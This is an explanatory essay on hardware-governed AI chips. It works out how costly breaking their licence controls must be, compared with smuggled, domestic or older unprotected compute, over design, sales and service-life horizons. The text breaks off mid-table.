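# How strong should a governed AI chip's tamper protection be when other routes to compute get cheaper or dearer during its life?

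## What is a governed AI chip, and why compare the cost of breaking it with other ways of getting compute?

An AI chip is a processor built for the large volumes of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. Chips differ widely in speed, so it helps to count computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work. A chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half of one. A governed chip is an AI chip with built-in controls on who may use it and how, typically a licence that it must renew to keep working. An unprotected chip has no such controls, usually because it was made before they existed.

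Governments care about these chips because they are the ingredient of advanced AI that is hardest to copy. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that data and algorithms spread easily around the world, whereas hardware is physical and comes from a few companies, most of them in countries allied with the United States. They estimate that a typical frontier training run uses more than 100,000 H100 chips. The fear is that the resulting systems could be misused. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists mass surveillance, cyberattacks and the design of new biological weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the US rule that widened the first chip restrictions of October 2022, gives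 national security as its purpose.

Export rules of this kind apply at the point of sale and are harder to enforce afterwards. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), exporters and officials have no reliable way to learn who holds a chip once it has left the country. A smuggler can set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars. In one reported case, a buyer ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

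A governed chip would have the restriction built in. Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, a modest step in that direction that would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a possible second stage in which the government could mandate anti-tamper features or throttling within two years. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is sceptical of the whole approach, arguing that AI has outgrown policies centred on hardware. If that is right, chip controls achieve less than their advocates hope, however well the chips resist tampering.

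### One licence, from issue to expiry

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version of the operating licence, which is easiest to understand by following one licence through its life.

The chip's owner sends the chip's identity number to the regulator, by email if need be, with whatever details of use and location the regulator wants. If the regulator approves, it creates a small file with its own serial number that identifies the chip and states how many clock cycles (ticks of the processor's internal clock) the chip may run. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about twelve days at a billion cycles per second, or about six days at two billion. The regulator signs the file with a secret cryptographic key. The chip holds the matching public key, which lets it check that the signature is genuine but can't be used to forge one.

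When the chip starts up, it looks in its memory for a licence file and checks that the licence names this chip, that its serial number is higher than any the chip has used before, that its allowance is plausible, and that its signature is genuine. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, and adds the allowance to an internal meter. It then works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it stops computing until it finds another valid licence. Other designs slow the chip instead of stopping it.

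A regulator can therefore cut off an owner by issuing no more licences, without sending the chip a signal. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calls this a deadman's switch and notes that no signal can reliably reach a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding, with no internet connection.

As a commercial precedent, Intel sells licences that unlock features on some of its processors. But security features on current chips mostly protect the owner's data from outsiders, while an off-switch must withstand the owner, who is the likely attacker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty hardware governance mechanisms, still places off-switches among those that need research and development.

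### Resistance, evidence and response

Tamper resistance is how hard it is for someone holding the chip to remove or bypass its controls. O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for measures that put tampering beyond the means of every relevant attacker, and call measures "tamper-resistant" if they do so for only some attackers.

Tamper evidence lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has broken into a chip, even if the chip is quite easy to break into. This only helps if someone inspects the chip. CNAS therefore suggests tamper evidence as a nearer-term goal where occasional physical inspections are possible, followed by stronger protection to make inspections less important.

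Tamper response is what the chip or its enclosure does when it detects interference, such as erasing the keys it needs to start or permanently disabling itself. It also increases tamper resistance, because an attacker who ruins some chips has to pay for those as well as the ones that survive.

None of this transfers easily from the smart cards and small controllers that most existing security research focuses on. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, so any sealed enclosure has to let the heat out. An enclosure that keeps attackers away from the chip also keeps repair staff away, and even rare false alarms become a nuisance across thousands of chips. Protection therefore burdens honest users too, which is a reason to ask how much of it is enough.

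The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), which proposes flexible controls built into AI hardware, sets the strictest available standard for tamper protection. It requires that there be no technically viable way to get around the controls short of destroying the device, even with highly sophisticated physical tampering. The goal is clear, but designers can't tell when they have met it, because nobody can show that a chip would resist every possible attack. The standard also doesn't account for other ways an attacker could get compute.

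### What the attacker pays

A freed chip is a governed chip that still works after someone has removed its controls. The break cost is everything an attacker spends to get one. Part of this cost is fixed, and the rest grows with the number of chips.

The one-off cost is the cost of finding a method: specialists, equipment, time, and the chips lost in experiments. The per-chip cost is the cost of applying the method to each further chip, including the chips it ruins. The attacker also has to obtain the governed chip in the first place. Putting these together:

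break cost = price of the governed chip + (one-off cost ÷ number of chips freed) + per-chip cost

The one-off cost of finding a way to break a chip's protection can be large in total but small per chip for an attacker who uses it on many chips. Petrie's 2025 design aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and its main opponent is something like a clandestine project with a billion dollars. If, as an extreme case, the project spent the whole billion on finding a method, the cost would be $100,000 per chip over 10,000 chips, probably enough to deter most people. Over 100,000 chips, it would be $10,000 per chip.

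For this reason, Petrie's earlier paper gives priority to defending against attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. The 2025 design scatters thousands of small, independent security blocks across each chip for the same reason. Defeating one block achieves nothing, and the attacker has to repeat the work on every chip, so the per-chip cost stays high. To limit how many chips one method will open, O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design from chip to chip and fixing known weaknesses in each new generation, so that attackers have to start again.

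### The comparison on a single date

Someone who wants unrestricted compute can get it without breaking a governed chip. The alternative routes are smuggling chips, buying older unprotected ones, and buying domestic chips, meaning chips designed and made inside the export-controlled country, here mostly China. The replacement value of a freed chip is the cost of the alternative compute it would replace over the rest of its service life, the years for which it is worth running.

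On any given date, protection is strong enough if the break cost exceeds the replacement value on the cheapest alternative route.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a governed chip sells for $50,000 and does the work of two H100s. An attacker wants to free 10,000 chips using a method with a one-off cost of $200 million and a further cost of $5,000 per chip. The one-off cost adds $20,000 per chip, so the break cost, including the chip's price, is $75,000. Suppose also that a smuggled H100-equivalent costs $40,000, a domestic one $50,000 and an older unprotected one $35,000, and that all of these chips last equally long and cost the same to run. The cheapest replacement for a freed chip is then two H100-equivalents of older hardware, at $70,000. Breaking costs $5,000 more than that, so the protection is narrowly sufficient. If the attacker could free 50,000 chips, the one-off cost would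 fall to $4,000 per chip and the break cost to $59,000, and the protection would be insufficient.

The alternative must also be available in the quantity the attacker wants. If only 5,000 H100-equivalents of older hardware were on the market, an attacker who wanted the compute of 10,000 governed chips would have to smuggle the other 15,000 H100-equivalents. The average replacement value would rise to $77,500 per chip, and breaking the chips would become the cheaper option.

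If the designer doubles the break cost to $150,000, very little changes, because the attacker who was going to buy older chips at $70,000 still buys them. The extra strength has a little value, since it allows for error in the estimates and may stop a particular group that lacks the contacts to use the other routes. But it does not reduce the compute available to anyone who can use them.

Passing the test means only that tampering is not the easiest way to get unrestricted compute, which may still be easy to get by other means. If smuggled chips were cheap and plentiful, a weakly protected chip would pass, but its controls would keep very little compute from anyone.

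### Why "more than compliance" is a different test

Ansari proposes a standard that sounds similar but varies across three tiers of attacker. The first tier is commercial actors trying to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties. The second is well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions, who could mount physical attacks, but only selectively. The third is states with specialised semiconductor laboratories, which could defeat individual chips, though Ansari judges it economically implausible even for them to defeat thousands one at a time. For the first two tiers, Ansari wants circumvention to cost more than compliance. For states, Ansari asks only that circumvention leave evidence that can be detected later, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections.

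For a company that can get a licence, a sensible requirement is that breaking the chip should cost more than complying, which is usually a low bar. Suppose paperwork and fees come to $2,000 over the chip's life. The company already owns the chip, so in the example above breaking it would cost a further $25,000. Protection a tenth as strong would still be enough, since breaking it would cost $2,500.

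A buyer who cannot get a licence from any regulator can comply only by going without the compute, so complying costs the buyer whatever that compute is worth to them. Suppose it is worth $200,000 per chip. If breaking the chip costs $75,000, Ansari's compliance test would require the designer to raise that cost by $125,000. But this buyer already has no reason to break the chip, because equivalent compute is on sale elsewhere for $70,000.

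Both tests are based on attackers taking the cheapest option actually open to them. For some, complying is one of those options. It isn't for the people export controls are meant to exclude, so for them the cost of other routes to compute determines how expensive breaking the chip needs to be.

The detectability standard for states depends on whether someone can inspect the chips and whether the state minds if they find tampering, not on prices. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and tamper evidence is useful in the first two. A state that openly removes the controls from chips on its own territory has little to fear from an inspector's report, and the usual sanction of withholding the next licence has no effect on a chip that no longer needs one. Ansari is largely concerned with treaties, where inspection is part of the agreement. Without a treaty, the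 standard has to rest mostly on the cost comparison.

### The date problem

The prices above are all from one moment, but the designer has to choose the protection well before anyone attacks the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security, and Ansari cites a further four years for such chips to spread widely enough to matter. Software updates can fix some weaknesses after sale, but they can't change the chip's physical layout.

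The other ways of getting compute change over time. Stricter enforcement makes smuggling more expensive, domestic chips may get cheaper, and the stock of older unprotected chips wears out. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study, starts from the observation that the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. The cost of breaking a governed chip can also change, since O'Gara and colleagues note that some of the equipment attackers use is getting cheaper.

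The chip in the earlier example costs $75,000 to break. If enforcement and wear raise the price of the cheapest alternative from $35,000 to $45,000 per H100-equivalent, the replacement value of a freed chip rises to $90,000. That is more than the break cost, so a chip that passed when it went on sale now fails, although nothing about it has changed. If the price of domestic chips instead falls to $20,000 per H100-equivalent, the replacement value is $40,000, less than the price of the governed chip itself, and owners have been putting up with protection that deters nobody.

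## How long does the protection have to hold?

The relevant period runs from the design freeze, when the chip's physical layout becomes final, until the last chip of that design is no longer worth running. That is about ten years for a chip that sells for three years and then stays useful for six. The evidence is better for some parts of this estimate than for others, and the answer also depends on what the attacker wants the chip for.

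### From design freeze to retirement

Two other dates, first sale and last sale, fall between the freeze and retirement. Attackers can get a chip to study once sales begin. A chip sold on the final day still has its whole service life ahead of it, and by then attackers have had the entire sales period to look for a way to defeat the protection. If they find one in the third year of sales, they can use it on new chips.

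Three years is a reasonable guess for the sales period. Nvidia's H100 generation entered the installed stock in early 2023. By January 2026 the H100 itself brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Sales of the H200, a later chip of the same generation, lasted a little longer. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes Nvidia moving manufacturing capacity from the H200 to a newer design in March 2026, after sales to China stalled.

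The gap between freeze and first sale is less well documented. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites three years from design to rollout for major changes at Nvidia, and notes that the company doesn't publish its timelines. The freeze falls somewhere within those three years, so the figure of one to two years from freeze to first sale is an assumption.

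Petrie and Aarne also consider components that could be added to finished chips, whose design could be settled later than the chip's own layout, and firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip, which can change after sale. With either option, the designer doesn't have to forecast as far ahead, but an attacker may find an added component easier to detach than circuitry inside the chip.

### What the published estimates measure

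The 2024 CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years covers only the work of hardening the chips, which ends before any are sold. It helps to date the freeze, but doesn't indicate how long the protection must last after that.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that protected chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from the day the manufacturer starts work, to displace unprotected ones in frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced models. They allow one to four years to get the changes into all the leading designs. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years, a range from the research institute Epoch AI, for the old generation of chips to lose its use at the frontier after a new one launches.

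Epoch measured only each Nvidia generation's share of the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips, using Nvidia's revenue and a dataset of large AI clusters that covers roughly a fifth of the spending. It found that older generations tend to fall below half of the total around four years after their introduction. Epoch's analysis doesn't give the 2.7-to-3.9-year range, and a generation's share of the total doesn't measure how useful its chips are.

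The range fits Epoch's figures if "no longer useful" means "a small part of the total". The A100 generation entered the stock in the second quarter of 2020. The previous generation, the V100, made up 11% of the total 2.75 years later and 4% a year after that. But most of those V100s were still installed. Epoch estimates that the V100 generation's computing power fell by only about a quarter from its peak to the end of 2024, while its share of the total fell from 96% to 2%.

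The share fell mainly because the total grew so fast, by about 2.3 times a year according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a generation that makes up the whole stock and then stops selling shrinks to a tenth of it in about 2.8 years, even if every chip stays in use. If the total grew only 1.5 times a year, this would take 5.7 years. Petrie and Aarne likewise note that their own range would lengthen if growth slowed. Epoch has since found that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023, with inconclusive signs of a further slowdown.

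The 3.7-to-7.9-year range is therefore the time governed chips take to dominate the frontier. Over that period, unprotected chips become a smaller share of the supply, and attackers have more need to defeat the protection on governed ones. The protection has to hold beyond the end of that period.

### Physical, accounting and economic life

Physical life is how long a chip can run. Engineers often report the mean time between failures, which is the chips' total running time divided by the number of faults. Epoch compared two cases. A cluster of 18,688 Nvidia Titan processors, observed for six years, averaged 2.9 years between failures per chip. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s had 268 chip-related failures in 54 days, or about nine years between failures per chip. Many such faults don't destroy the chip, so Epoch treats both figures as lower bounds on lifespan. It assumed an average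 lifespan of five years and found that its growth estimate barely changed when it assumed three or nine instead. The H100 figure comes from less than two months of use, so it is weak evidence of how chips behave in their sixth year.

Records of actual use are more informative. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that operators of Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, use processors intensively for five to six years, keeping them busy 85% to 94% of the time, and then move them to lighter work for several more years. The study assumes a total service life of ten years.

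Accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads a chip's cost in its books. A company that spreads $30,000 over six years instead of five reports $1,000 less in costs each year, even though the chip itself is unchanged. The Stack reports that Meta lengthened the accounting life of its servers from four years in 2022 to five and a half in 2025, and that the last extension cut its reported costs by about $2.9 billion that year. Microsoft moved from four years to six in 2022, and Amazon moved to six in early 2024. These periods cover servers and, in some cases, networking equipment in general, so they aren't direct estimates for AI chips.

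The investor Michael Burry thinks the big cloud companies depreciate their AI chips over too many years. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, he accused them of understating depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, given that Nvidia now releases a new architecture roughly every year. In 2024, an unnamed Google architect put the service life of data-centre AI processors at one to three years.

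A chip's service life is also called its economic life. According to Fortune (2026), companies replace AI hardware long before it wears out because each new generation does far more computing per watt and the big cloud companies are short of electricity. A company with a fixed power supply may do better to scrap a working chip and use its electricity to run a new one.

But this only works if the data hall can power and cool the new chip. Tom's Hardware notes that an eight-processor A100 server draws at most 6.5 kilowatts, while Nvidia's recent racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling. Older halls typically supply about 20 kilowatts per rack, so their owners can't install the new racks without rebuilding. They keep the A100s running because they have no better use for the space and power.

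An attacker who can't buy new chips because of export controls has no newer chip to use the electricity on, so an old chip may be worth running for almost as long as it physically works. The depreciation periods in cloud companies' accounts could therefore understate how long a chip freed from its controls would be worth having.

### How a chip's yearly value falls with age

Epoch assumes that a chip's price falls 30% a year, which roughly matches reports that A100s and H100s sold for half their original price after two years. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) lists eBay prices for two older Nvidia chips. By March 2026, an A100 with 40 GB of memory cost $1,900, 84% below its original price after nearly six years. A V100 cost $60, a fall of more than 99% after nearly eight years.

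A steady 30% annual fall would leave the A100 at about 13% of its original price, close to the actual 16%, but it would leave the V100 at about 6%, ten times the actual figure. The researchers conclude that depreciation accelerates with age.

A chip's resale price reflects all its remaining years of use, while its rent reflects the value of one year. *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026), from the Chinese price-reporting service SMM, lists the average rent for an eight-chip A100 server in the Yangtze River Delta at 39,000 yuan a month. An H100 server in the north-west was on offer at 87,000 yuan and an H200 server at 132,000. Per chip, that is about 58,500 yuan a year for the A100, 130,500 for the H100 and 198,000 for the H200. The A100, which came out in 2020, therefore earned about 45% as much as the H100, which came out in 2023. The leases differ in length and region,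 so the ratios are approximate.

At about seven yuan to the dollar, renting an A100 for a year costs over $8,000, more than four times the chip's eBay price. The two prices aren't directly comparable, because the rent is for a version with twice the memory, in a working server, in a country short of chips. Still, the gap is a reason not to use second-hand prices from an open market to estimate what compute costs an attacker elsewhere.

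Rents on leases of different lengths also suggest how the market expects rents to change. In August, H100 servers in the north-west cost 75,000 to 76,000 yuan a month on contracts of four to five years, about 13% less than October's one-year offer. If owners and tenants had expected rents to fall 30% a year, the five-year rate should have been about 45% lower than the one-year rate. A 13% discount implies an expected fall of about 7% a year. This is a rough inference, because the offers were two months apart and a tenant may pay extra to secure chips during a shortage.

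How much an attacker gains by breaking the protection on an old chip depends on how fast the chip's yearly value falls. If it falls 30% a year over a six-year life, the last three years account for about a quarter of the chip's total value. If it falls 7% a year, they account for about 45%, so a three-year-old chip is still an attractive target.

### Whether the shortage of 2026 has lengthened service lives

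In 2026 rents for old chips went up. 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), a Taiwanese news report citing the data firm Silicon Data, says the hourly rent for an H100 rose from just under $2 at the start of the year to nearly $3 by August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that found rents had risen 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200 since January. Even the A100 rented for more than at the start of the year. Every chip in the analysis rented for 9% to 143% more than it would have if its value had declined evenly to zero over six years.

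The two sets of figures differ sharply on the price of the B200, one of Nvidia's newer chips. Silicon Data reports a rise from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80, while Andreessen Horowitz reports that the price more than doubled. Andreessen Horowitz's analysis is later, which may explain some of the difference. The price clearly rose, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

Contracts have become longer too. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has signed an A100 contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's debut. CoreWeave may have bought those chips well after 2020, so the contract doesn't prove a nine-year service life, but it does show that a design can still earn money nine years after its first sale. CoreWeave has an interest in persuading investors that its chips last, but a signed contract is better evidence than a forecast. The Chinese H200 offer was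 for five years, which would keep those chips working until 2031.

Purchase prices also suggest that these servers stay valuable for years. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports one quote of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server and a top rent of 85,000 yuan a month. At that rent, a buyer would need 40 months to recover the price, before electricity and staff costs, so the purchase makes sense only if the server stays valuable for well over three years. SMM cautions against reading much into a single quote.

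Meta's decision is weaker evidence. In 2026 it extended the planned life of some older data centres because it couldn't get enough memory for new servers. The Technology Express' *Meta Extends Server Lifespan to 7 Years Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) reports an increase from six to seven years for certain servers, which seem to be mainly older machines without AI chips.

The shortage has probably lengthened the economic life of AI chips for now, though it hasn't made them more durable. The effect could fade before a new governed chip goes on sale. CNAS reports that the chief executive of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, does not expect supply to meet demand until 2027, while the head of the memory maker SK Hynix has suggested that the memory shortage could last until 2030. A chip whose design is finalized in 2027 would still be in use well into the 2030s. Six years is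 a sensible central estimate of its service life, and ten is a serious possibility.

### How the attacker's purpose changes the horizon

Training a frontier model requires huge numbers of chips working together, and chips become a poor choice for it once they are far behind the latest generation. Inference, which means running a trained model, is less demanding, and even a $60 chip can do useful AI work. DumpsterCluster, a system built from retired chips, ran a version of Meta's Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

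Suppose a governed chip's successor arrives one year after the chip goes on sale. On Petrie and Aarne's range, the chip would stop being useful for frontier training 3.7 to 4.9 years after first sale. If the design is frozen a year before first sale, the protection would have to hold for roughly five to six years after the freeze against an attacker who cares only about frontier training. An attacker who wants to run models would still value the chip for several years after that.

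The training horizon also assumes that the attacker can get newer chips. A country that can't buy them may go on training its best models on older hardware, and those models will improve more slowly than the world's best.

The table below gives three cases for how long the protection must hold, counted from the design freeze. The short case applies to an attacker who only wants up-to-date hardware for frontier training. The middle case uses the six-year central estimate of service life, and the long case uses the ten years assumed for Jean Zay.

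| Interval | Short case | Middle case | Long case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design freeze to first sale (assumed) | 1 year | 1 year | 2 years |
| First sale to last sale | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| Service life of the last chips sold | 3 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| Total | 6 years | 10 years | 16 years |

With a freeze in January 2027, the middle case has sales from 2028 to the start of 2031 and the last chips retiring at the start of 2037. The long case ends in 2043. Few forecasts of chip prices are reliable that far ahead, but the later years also matter less because a chip near retirement has little work left to do. The calculation of the required break cost has to account for how much work a chip has left.

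### How protection ages

The chip's layout stays the same while attackers learn and their tools improve, so some weaknesses can become permanent. In Petrie's 2025 design, the key that the chip uses to check licences is built into the circuit. If someone stole the regulator's matching secret key, or worked it out with a future quantum computer, they could issue licences for every chip with the built-in key, and no update could replace the key in those chips. Petrie therefore suggests different keys for different batches of chips and a mixture of cryptographic methods on each chip.

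Software is easier to repair than hardware. CNAS proposes a security module that would stop a chip from operating unless its firmware was up to date, so owners would have to install fixes. This works only while the module is intact. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on firmware protections, in which an attacker substitutes altered code and disturbs the chip's voltage as it checks the code's signature. On chips without defences against this, the check can wrongly pass.

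Other protections run down through use. Petrie sizes several parts of the 2025 design for five years of licences. One version counts licences by permanently writing one memory bit for each. With daily licences, 2,000 bits cover the five years and run out after about five and a half. The designer then has to choose between stopping the chip for an honest owner and weakening the safeguard against reusing old licences.

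Another version avoids cryptography and uses a 10,000-bit secret shared by the chip and the regulator. Each licence reveals 50 of the bits. Petrie allows for 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most half the secret. An attacker trying to forge a licence would then know roughly 25 of the 50 bits needed and have to guess the rest. Trying all of the roughly 33 million combinations would take about a year at one guess per second.

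If the same chip stayed in use for seven and a half years, 150 licences could reveal three-quarters of the secret, leaving the attacker only 12 or 13 bits to guess. That would take an hour or two. After ten years there might be nothing left to guess. A larger secret would easily solve this, but only if the designer had planned for the longer life before the design was frozen. This version would be one of several kinds of security block on the chip, so its failure alone wouldn't unlock the chip. The main version, which uses random numbers and signatures, hardly weakens with use. Even if it were used for twice as long, the chance of a repeated random number would remain negligible.

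Official security certificates expire because protection ages. Validations under FIPS 140, the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic equipment, normally last five years, as do certificates under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. An expired certificate means that the evaluation is too old to rely on without a fresh look, not that anyone has broken the product. In the middle case above, a governed chip certified at first sale in 2028 would need one renewal, in 2033, to stay certified until the last chips retired in 2037. By the time of that renewal, sales of the design would have ended, and if the renewal failed, the regulator couldn't strengthen the chips that attackers already held.

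## How is the required break cost calculated when the alternatives keep moving?

Protection has to pass the cost comparison for as long as a freed chip would be worth having, which is about nine years from first sale in the middle case above. The break cost and the replacement value both change over time, so the comparison has to use their values on each date.

Published work gives the principle for setting the break cost but not a way to calculate it. Petrie and Aarne consider a governed chip secure enough when bypassing its controls would, in most circumstances, cost most actors more than they would gain. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021), a study of smart cards, notes that hardware attacks tend to be expensive and that the rewards may or may not justify them.

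Searches found no published formula that compares the cost of freeing a chip with the cost of other compute over the chip's life. The calculation below therefore combines two standard accounting methods: the cost per usable unit when some units are ruined, and the present value of a series of future costs. The closest formal model, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), does not include chip prices. It covers whether two rival states would keep an agreement to restrict AI development. If winning an AI race is worth 1.5 times as much to a state as continued cooperation, and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe for both sides, a state gains by cheating only if it has more than a 74% chance of winning.

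### The cost of one freed chip

The sum given earlier included ruined chips in the per-chip cost. It is more useful to separate them:

break cost = (F/N + v + P) ÷ y

F is the one-off cost of finding a way to break the protection, N is the number of chips the attacker works on, v is the cost of the work on each chip, P is the price of the governed chip, and y is the share of chips that still work afterwards. Dividing by y spreads the cost of the ruined chips over the ones that still work.

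Suppose an attacker spends $50 million finding a way to break the tamper protection, then uses it on 10,000 chips. Each chip costs $20,000 to buy and $3,000 to work on, and 70% still work afterward. Including a $5,000 share of the $50 million, the attacker spends $28,000 per chip, or $280 million in total. That yields 7,000 freed chips at $40,000 each.

Petrie and Aarne list much the same factors for how far a hardware attack could scale: the success rate, the availability of equipment, and the time and cost of each modification. They note that someone trying to escape licensing might need to modify thousands or even millions of chips, whereas someone stealing a single AI model might need to modify only one.

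The break cost depends heavily on how many chips the attacker works on. With 1,000 chips, the one-off cost is $50,000 per chip and the break cost is about $104,300. With 100,000 chips, the break cost is about $33,600. It can't fall below about $32,900 at any scale, because the attacker still has to pay for the chips, the work and the chips that are ruined. In this example, the billion-dollar project in Petrie's 2025 design could afford to work on about 41,000 chips and would free about 29,000 of them, at roughly $34,600 each.

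The price P stands for whatever the attacker gives up by using the chip this way, which for a buyer is the purchase price. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, values 1,700 H100-class chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. Using that price instead of $20,000 raises the break cost in the example from $40,000 to about $47,100. If the attacker has to smuggle the governed chip too, P includes the smuggler's premium.

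An owner who already has a licensed chip gives up its legitimate use, or the money from selling it, by breaking it. If the regulator has stopped renewing the licence and the owner can't sell the chip, the owner gives up nothing, so P is zero and the break cost falls to $8,000 ÷ 0.7, or about $11,400. Withholding a licence is the regulator's main sanction, but it also makes breaking the chip much cheaper for the person it is meant to stop.

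The formula also covers attacks through software. Aarne and Petrie contrast physical tampering, which is slow and labour-intensive, with a software or firmware flaw that might let an attacker compromise many chips quickly. If finding such a flaw cost the same $50 million, and using it cost almost nothing and ruined no chips, the break cost over 10,000 chips would be $25,000 per chip, or $5,000 for the owner with a useless licensed chip.

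### The value of the years that remain

The replacement value adds up year by year. The owner still has to pay for the freed chip's electricity, cooling and space, so those costs come off each year's saving. For a chip that has been in use for t years and has a service life of L years, the replacement value is:

R(t) = the sum, for each year s from t + 1 to L, of [c(s) − r(s)] ÷ (1 + d)^(s − t − 1)

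Here c(s) is the cost of the alternative compute in year s, r(s) is the cost of running the freed chip that year, and d is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the attacker values later money less than money today. The exponent assumes that the attacker pays at the start of each year. If c(s) is less than r(s), year s counts as zero, because the owner would switch the freed chip off.

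Rents are already yearly costs, but purchase prices have to be converted. Suppose a domestic chip that does the same work costs $36,000, lasts four years and costs $3,000 a year to run. Spread over four years, the purchase price is $9,000 a year, so the alternative costs $12,000 a year in total. If the freed chip costs $2,000 a year to run, the net saving is $10,000 a year. This order of magnitude is plausible because the one-year Chinese rent for an H100 quoted earlier comes to about $18,600.

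The cheapest route may change during the chip's life. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists smuggling, uncontrolled chips and cloud access as short-term ways around export controls, and predicts that denying compute would encourage a separate supply chain in the longer term. Suppose smuggled compute costs a net $10,000 in the first year and rises by $2,000 each year, while domestic compute costs $20,000, $16,000, $12,000, $8,000 and $6,000. Over five years, smuggling alone would cost $70,000 and domestic compute alone $62,000. An attacker who took the cheaper route each year, smuggling for two years and then switching to domestic compute, would pay $48,000.

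Using the cheapest route in each year assumes that the attacker can switch every year, which is easy with rented compute. An attacker who must buy chips outright commits to a route for several years and will usually pay more. The calculation therefore gives a lower bound on the replacement value, and a designer who relies on it may make the protection too weak.

A freed chip is worth no more to an attacker than the compute it provides. If the alternative costs $20,000 a year but an attacker would pay only $12,000 for the compute, the chip is worth only $12,000 a year to that attacker. So c(s) should be the lower of the alternative's cost and the compute's value to the attacker. The same chip can therefore have different replacement values for a start-up, a criminal group and a state.

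### Three paths for the cost of alternatives

Suppose the chip in the example lasts five years, with no discounting. The cheapest alternative, net of the freed chip's running cost, could follow one of three invented paths:

- Flat: $10,000 in each year, for a replacement value at sale of $50,000.
- Falling: $10,000, $8,000, $6,000, $4,000 and $2,000, for a total of $30,000.
- Rising: $10,000, $10,000, $20,000, $20,000 and $20,000, for a total of $80,000.

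All three cost the same in the first year, so a designer who looked only at current prices couldn't tell them apart. The table compares the three totals with the break cost at different scales.

| Chips worked on | Break cost | Falling path ($30,000) | Flat path ($50,000) | Rising path ($80,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $104,300 | Protection holds | Protection holds | Protection holds |
| 10,000 | $40,000 | Protection holds | Protection fails | Protection fails |
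| 100,000 | $33,600 | Protection holds | Protection fails | Protection fails |

On the falling path, tampering doesn't pay for buyers at any scale, since the break cost never drops below about $32,900. It starts to pay at about 4,200 chips on the flat path and about 1,500 on the rising path. The path therefore affects both how many attackers are worth worrying about and how much each would gain. At 10,000 chips, an attacker on the flat path frees 7,000 chips, which replace $350 million of compute, for a net saving of $70 million. On the rising path, the net saving is $280 million.

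An attacker who would pay at most a net $8,000 a year for the compute would value a freed chip at $40,000 on both the flat and the rising path. That equals the break cost at 10,000 chips, so protection just holds. On the flat path, protection therefore fails only against attackers who value the compute at more than a net $8,000 a year.

Discounting can change the result in a close case. At 10% a year, the replacement values fall to about $41,700 on the flat path, $26,600 on the falling path and $64,300 on the rising path. The flat-path value is still slightly above the $40,000 break cost. But if the attacker would have paid for the alternative compute at the end of each year instead of the start, that value would be about $37,900 and the protection would hold. When a detail this small changes the answer, the designer should treat the break cost and the replacement value as equal.

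### What happens as the chip ages

If future costs are known and savings are not discounted, a chip's replacement value never rises as it ages, because each passing year removes that year's saving from the total and no year's saving is negative. So a chip that passes the test when sold will pass for the rest of its life, as long as its break cost stays the same and other costs follow the expected path.

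With heavy discounting, the replacement value can rise as the chip ages. Suppose alternative compute costs a net $1,000 in the first year and $20,000 in each of the next four. At a 10% discount rate, the replacement value is about $64,400 at sale and about $69,700 a year later, because the expensive years are closer. This happens only when the cost jumps steeply. On the earlier example's rising path, the value still falls every year at 10%.

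The table shows the undiscounted replacement value at each age. The last two columns give the break cost for 10,000 chips, first with the governed chip's price fixed at $20,000 and then with that price falling 30% a year, the rate Epoch AI assumed for AI chips in general.

| Chip's age | Flat path | Falling path | Rising path | Break cost, fixed price | Break cost, falling price |
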